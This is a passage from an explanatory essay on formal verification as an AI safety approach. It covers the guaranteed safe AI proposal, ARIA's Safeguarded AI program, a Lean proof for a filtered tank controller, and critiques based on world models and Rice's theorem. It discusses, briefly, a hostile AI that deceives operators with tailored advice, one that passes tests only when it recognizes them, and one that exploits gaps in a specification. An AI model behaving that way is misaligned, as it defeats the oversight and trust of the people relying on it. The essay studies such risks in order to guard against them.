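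In a 2024 follow-up, Wilson Wu (not the Wu of TacticZero) and colleagues studied networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their explanation of how these networks work gave a proof of accuracy that was about three times as fast as checking every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. These networks had a single hidden layer, so they were far simpler than a language model.

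### Whether anyone can explain a large model

Nobody has a similar explanation of a whole frontier model. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) said that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how models work. The team had found this difficult, and now favors research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

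Some recent results are more encouraging. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each side is called a pole. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main function, and that only about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters but presents the argument as a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

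Even if these estimates are right, a proof needs more than a label for each neuron. We can't tell from the label "detects references to ships" how strongly the neuron responds to every other input, or how much a weak response could change the answer. And if a network has a million poles, 3% is 30,000 poles for which the proof would have to assume the worst. A proof has to cover the exceptions, unlike a monitor, which can be useful if it is right most of the time.

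### What better proof search could change

AI provers could probably help a great deal with training code. George and colleagues name coverage as one of TorchLean's main limitations, because every new operation needs a definition, a derivative rule and a rule for bounds. Agents already do well-defined tasks like these in other verification projects. AI can also write the solvers. Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, settled 3,108 tasks, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

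Better search could also reduce the number of cases in a proof about bounds. Choosing which unit to split is much like choosing a tactic, and a good choice can determine the states of many other units at once. A solver called ACT uses ideas from Monte Carlo tree search. It came tenth, but its rank doesn't measure how much that part of its design helped. But no search method can prove a false property, and over a third of the winner's answers were counterexamples. In those cases, the developers have to change the network or accept a weaker property.

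Finding compact proofs may be an especially good use of AI, because nobody has to trust the AI's explanation of the network. An agent could propose thousands of explanations, and a verified program could calculate the bound that each one supports. But this would work only if a short explanation exists. Parts of a large network may have no simple structure, and then every proof about them would be long.

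The lack of a formal statement is a different kind of problem, because proof search can't begin without one. It already affects one of the competition's benchmarks. There is no formula for whether an image shows a vehicle ten meters away, so the benchmark uses a second neural network to estimate the distance, and solvers must prove that the estimate is close to the requested value. If the second network misjudges an image, the property can be true even though the vehicle is at the wrong distance.

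A developer could do the same for a language model by training a classifier to recognize deception and trying to prove that the model never writes anything the classifier flags. Any mistake in the classifier would carry over to the theorem. The theorem would also have to cover an enormous number of prompts, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Whether an answer is deceptive often depends on facts about the world that appear in neither network. Some researchers would rather verify a guard that checks a network's actions than the network itself, but they too would need a formal statement of which actions are safe.

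## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and the place of provers in it

To prove that a guard makes an AI system safe, researchers have to describe formally how the system's actions affect the world and which results are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general proposal around this idea. The paper has 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

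Under the guaranteed safe AI proposal, an AI system comes with a safety guarantee that has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate may instead be weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

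Proofs about a network's outputs do not include a world model. They can show that a drone's controller never outputs a command for more than full power, but not that the drone never hits anyone, because that also depends on the wind and on where people are standing.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give strong guarantees. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers also have to assume that a system will behave the same way when nobody is testing it, but a system that recognizes tests could pass them all and still be dangerous.

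### How strong each part can be

There are many ways to build each part. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
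| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten rules for limited properties | random tests built from a template |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | an automatic search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | parts written by AI and audited by people | the same search, using the system's internal states |
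| 6 | | handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | a random search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

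A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A formal proof in Lean or HOL4 would be at level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues consider that sufficient because people only have to understand the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

The top level for world models has no model, because it applies to claims that don't depend on the world, for example that a program never prints a certain password, whatever input it receives.

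Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems too high, because an engineer's model usually rests on measurements and approximations, and nobody has proved that it follows from the laws of physics. Level 3 would fit most of these models better.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a range of human behavior rather than try to predict what a person will do. The proof then has to cover the whole range. For example, a model for a self-driving car could allow the driver in front to brake at any moment, as hard as the brakes permit. A wider range is a safer assumption, but if the range is very wide, staying parked may be the car's only provably safe action.

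### Proofs from an untrusted source

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made a more ambitious case for proof. They expect AI to become far more capable than people and think training it to share human preferences won't be reliable enough. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible.

Their argument extends the usual division between an untrusted search and a small trusted checker to an AI that may be hostile. Suppose the AI designs a controller for a power station and supplies a proof that the controller never overheats the reactor. If the checker accepts the proof, the operators know that the theorem is true, whatever the AI's motives. They can't get the same assurance from the AI's advice, test results or explanation of its own reasoning, since a hostile AI could tailor any of those to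 deceive them.

Tegmark and Omohundro want software to carry its own proof, an idea that George Necula proposed in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. They divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the knowledge and algorithms that the task requires.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets it.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

AI would do most of this, but people would keep control of the second step, with AI helping them find omissions. The final code would usually not be a neural network, because networks seem too messy to verify. AI would use networks to discover algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code. Hardware would enforce the scheme. A graphics processor, for example, would not run code without a valid proof.

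The argument is sound for the theorem itself, but a hostile source makes faults in the checker and gaps in the specification more dangerous. Independent and verified checkers make the faults harder to exploit. The gaps matter more because a human programmer is unlikely to write the worst program that a specification allows, while a hostile AI could search for that program and give a valid proof that it meets the specification.

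### A worked example

Suppose a neural network controls the temperature of a chemical tank. Let *x* be the difference in degrees from the target temperature. Every minute, the network heats or cools the tank by some amount *u*, and outside influences such as the weather change the temperature by a further amount *d*. The world model is

x_new = x + u + d, where *d* is between −0.5 and 0.5

The specification is that *x* must always stay between −1 and 1.

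We can't easily prove anything about the network, so we put a filter between it and the heater. The filter allows an action only if x + u is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the tank is 0.8 degrees too warm and the network asks for another 0.3 degrees of heat, x + u would be 1.1, so the filter rejects the action and substitutes the nearest one it allows, which is to cool the tank by 0.3 degrees. In Lean, the main step of the safety proof is short:

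```
theorem stays_safe (x u d : ℝ)
    (allowed : |x + u| ≤ 1/2) (bounded : |d| ≤ 1/2) :
    |x + u + d| ≤ 1 := by
  rw [abs_le] at allowed bounded ⊢
  constructor <;> linarith [allowed.1, allowed.2, bounded.1, bounded.2]
```

We also have to show that the filter always has an action to allow. At the edge of the safe range, where *x* is 1, the equipment must be able to cool the tank by at least 0.5 degrees in one minute. If it can, and the tank starts in the safe range, then the tank is still in the range after one minute, therefore after two, and so on forever.

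The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so the tank would stay within one degree of the target even if the network were badly trained, enormous or hostile.

Suppose a cold night can lower the temperature by 0.8 degrees in a minute. The theorem is still true and Lean still accepts it, but one of its assumptions is false for this tank, so the guarantee no longer applies. From −0.5, the temperature can fall to −1.3. If the heater can add only 0.5 degrees a minute, the tank can lose another 0.3 degrees every minute for as long as the cold lasts.

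An engineer who knows about cold nights could make the filter stricter by allowing only actions that bring x + u within 0.2 of zero. The system then tolerates disturbances of up to 0.8, but the tank needs a stronger heater and the network has fewer actions to choose from.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how to allow for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification for *n* steps with probability at least

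(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the system takes one step a minute and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe is 59% for one year and 0.5% for ten years. The true probability may be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm, but a guarantee that lasts forever needs an assumption that is never wrong.

Another precaution is a monitor that compares each temperature reading with the model's prediction. If the disturbance gets close to 0.5, the monitor can shut down the process or call an operator before the model fails. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors and backup controllers of this kind for self-driving cars.

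### Which steps a learned prover can supply

| Step in the example | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|
| Decide that one degree is safe | chemists and the plant's owners |
| Establish that disturbances stay within 0.5 | measurements and engineering judgment |
| Design the filter | an engineer or an AI |
| Find a condition that stays true at every step | an engineer or a learned prover |
| Prove that it stays true | a learned prover |
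| Check the proof | the kernel |
| Notice when the assumptions fail | sensors and a monitor |

The fourth step was trivial for the tank because the specification itself stays true from one minute to the next, which isn't the case for most machines. A car that is 30 meters from a wall and moving at 20 meters per second hasn't crashed, so it still meets the specification "never hit the wall". But if its brakes can slow it by only 5 meters per second each second, it needs 40 meters to stop. A filter must therefore keep a stronger condition true, that the distance to the wall is at least v²/10, where *v* is the speed. This condition is easy to check but harder to find, as loop invariants are in software proofs.

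For a robot with many joints or a national power grid, people may be unable to write the condition by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Ammann suggests training a neural network to represent it. The network would calculate a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction, which keeps falling until the system comes to rest. A proof that the quantity always falls shows that the system settles down. This replaces a proof about a large controller with a proof about a smaller network, but the usual limits on verifying networks still apply.

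### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

Ammann's plan is for a £59 million research program at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was the program's first director. It began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Its aims have changed a lot since it began.

At first, ARIA wanted to show that powerful AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. According to an earlier version of its program page, *Safeguarded AI*, the program aimed to develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". A "gatekeeper" would stand between the AI and the world and let through only solutions with valid certificates. Ammann writes that ARIA hoped to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only in this form.

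ARIA planned three areas of work. The first was to create languages and software for writing models, specifications and certificates, the second to give £18 million to a nonprofit to develop the necessary machine learning, and the third to apply the results in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nine teams receive funding for applications |
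| November 2025 | ARIA announces that it has dropped the machine-learning area |
| Early 2026 | ARIA cancels the second round of applications to physical systems and turns to cybersecurity |
| May 2026 | Nora Ammann, the new director, publishes the revised plan |
| By December 2026 | Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million |

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced the nine teams, two of them led by Oxford. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why ARIA dropped the machine-learning area. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so general-purpose AI would probably soon have the abilities that ARIA had planned to pay for. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools that such models could use.

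The reason for leaving physical applications is more troubling for the original proposal. The current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that progress had disproved the program's hope that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that somebody has put behind it. If anyone can download a dangerous model, it makes more sense to protect the systems it might attack.

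The new projects therefore use AI to verify ordinary software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), an open letter to possible applicants, describes a plan for teams to work in eight-week periods while independent experts attack each team's work in every period. ARIA kept a call for further teams open in the autumn, offering each £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

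So far, the program has produced more theory and tools than finished applications. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, many on ways to combine different kinds of mathematical model. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with companies to test its tools. ARIA's program page doesn't list any AI controller in use with the kind of guarantee first planned.

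The changes have given theorem provers a larger role in the program and models of the physical world a smaller one. Provers are much better suited to software, because a programming language, unlike a drug supply chain, can have an exact definition.

### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Critics point out that no technology in physical use today comes with the kind of proof that Tegmark and Omohundro want. For example, there is no proof that a drone can't crash or that a DNA synthesis machine can't make smallpox. Such proofs would have been very valuable even without advanced AI, so their absence suggests that they are hard to produce.

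Engineers used formal verification to show that design faults would not cause a failure in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They had no proof that the spacecraft would land, since a parachute could tear or a transistor could break. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave most of the risk.

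Omohundro answers that formal methods are rare because they have taken so much expert labor, and that AI is about to greatly reduce the labor required. Engineers can also design new systems so that proofs about them are easy. This is a good answer for software, but we can't prove that a drone will never crash because we lack an accurate description of the drone, the air and everyone nearby, and easier proof search wouldn't supply one.

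Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have built precise models of fluids, materials and circuits on top of them. But a proof also requires knowing the state of the system at the start, and it has to be short enough to compute. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply.

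DNA is the hardest case that either side discusses. Nobody can simulate what an unfamiliar virus would do to a person over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a narrower and much more realistic goal, which is to build machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a prover could show that the comparison has no errors. But the theorem would cover only the listed sequences, so it wouldn't rule out a new pathogen or one that a customer assembled from harmless-looking fragments ordered from several suppliers.

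Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. The first is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is fair, and making them explicit is an advantage when there are few enough for people to check.

Their second reply is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if it can predict the world that well, accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try, while an attacker needs only one that works. The attacker can also rely on trial and error, and its knowledge may be stored in a network that nobody can audit.

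Even an accurate model may describe a different machine from the one in use. A customer who receives a proof about a chip has to know that their chip matches the design, with no defects or hidden additions. A user of an online AI service can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann lists this as an open problem and suggests cryptographic methods and supply-chain checks. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. All of these add physical assumptions that someone has to check.

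### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model and a specification don't solve the safety problem, because researchers then have to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

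How much this objection matters depends on whether the new question is easier to answer than the original. For the tank, "Is this enormous network safe?" became "Can the temperature change by more than 0.5 degrees a minute?", which is much easier because an engineer can answer it with a thermometer. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the world model has to include the people who might follow the advice and what would happen to them, and the specification has to define harm. The new question is at least as hard as the original, and a proof could make the answer look more certain than it is.

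Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable substitute for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimizes for it. They suggest starting with tasks that have simple specifications, such as securing a computer so that nobody can log in without the right credentials.

Any AI that acts outside a closed system poses a further difficulty, because proving that it can't harm anything else requires a model of everything it can reach. A security proof covers only the reverse case, in which the rest of the world might harm the program. Suppose an AI assistant sends a series of ordinary requests to an old database server, and the requests trigger an unknown fault. A proof could rule this out only if the world model included the server's code, with the fault in it. Omohundro's preferred solution is to verify the server too, so that no request can harm it. This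 could work for new infrastructure, but old systems would remain exposed for years.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can replace machine learning. Explicit programs are unlikely to match learned systems at tasks like recognizing speech, so companies would keep using neural networks. An AI that only writes tools isn't a stable alternative either, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer.

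This is a strong objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with ordinary code. It is weaker against a filter, which leaves the network in place and limits only its actions. But a filter may still block actions that are safe but have not been proved safe, so companies with competitors may decide to remove it.

Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one of several approaches. The dispute is mainly about how much risk it could remove.

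### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics go further and argue that proofs of safety are impossible in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the intuition that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is "most likely impossible". The best-known mathematical result that seems to support this is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a given property of what they compute and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

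Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever print the word "launch". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word if and only if P eventually stops, so the checker could tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so no such checker can exist.

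The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, just as it didn't prevent the proofs of seL4 and CompCert. A gatekeeper can reject any program without a proof. It will reject some safe programs, but it will never accept an unsafe one, provided that its checker and assumptions are correct.

Engineers can also design a system so that the hard question never comes up. In this program, `propose` can be anything at all:

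```
action = clip(propose(x), -1, 1)
```

The function `clip` replaces any number above 1 with 1 and any number below −1 with −1, so the action is between −1 and 1 whatever `propose` calculates. A time limit and a default action cover the possibility that `propose` never finishes. The filter on the tank works the same way.

Rice's theorem does not apply to an ordinary neural network of fixed size, because the network always finishes after a fixed number of operations and has finitely many possible inputs on a real computer. A program could in principle check every input, but there are far too many to check in practice. The theorem becomes relevant when an AI agent can write and run new programs without limit. A designer could then require a proof for each new program.

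Rice's theorem leaves open whether the systems that people can prove safe will be able to do enough useful work. An AI that can only control a heater is easy to contain, but people want AI that can run a company's computers or do research.

### What the provers of 2026 change

The objection from cost is much weaker than it was. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software for faults by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 1.5 million per library.

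No team of people could have written proofs on that scale. The result supports Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would do the slow part of verification. The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't need the usual assumption that the compiler is correct.

However, these proofs cover only chosen security properties, and a secure library can still calculate the wrong answer. They also concern ordinary code, for which the world model is mostly a description of a processor. So they don't resolve the objections about viruses, drones or harmful advice, where the difficulty comes before proof search begins.

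Better provers can help a little with those objections. Given two versions of a specification, an AI can look for a case that one allows and the other forbids, then ask people which version they meant, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024. A prover can also derive consequences from a world model for scientists to compare with measurements. If the model implies that a tank can never cool by more than 0.5 degrees a minute, one measurement of faster cooling would refute it. But the prover can't supply the measurement, and people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

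Stronger AI has also arrived without one of the proposal's safety measures. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to train the prover only on mathematics and computer science, and let it interact only with a proof checker, so that it would have little information about the outside world and no way to act on it. In 2026, much of the most impressive proving came from general-purpose models such as Claude, which have a great deal of information about the world and also work as agents on ordinary computers.

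This doesn't make their proofs any less valid, but the same models now also help write the code, the specifications and the world models, and a kernel can check only the proofs. Ammann accepts that the benefit of using AI in this work still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, and asks whether people should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.
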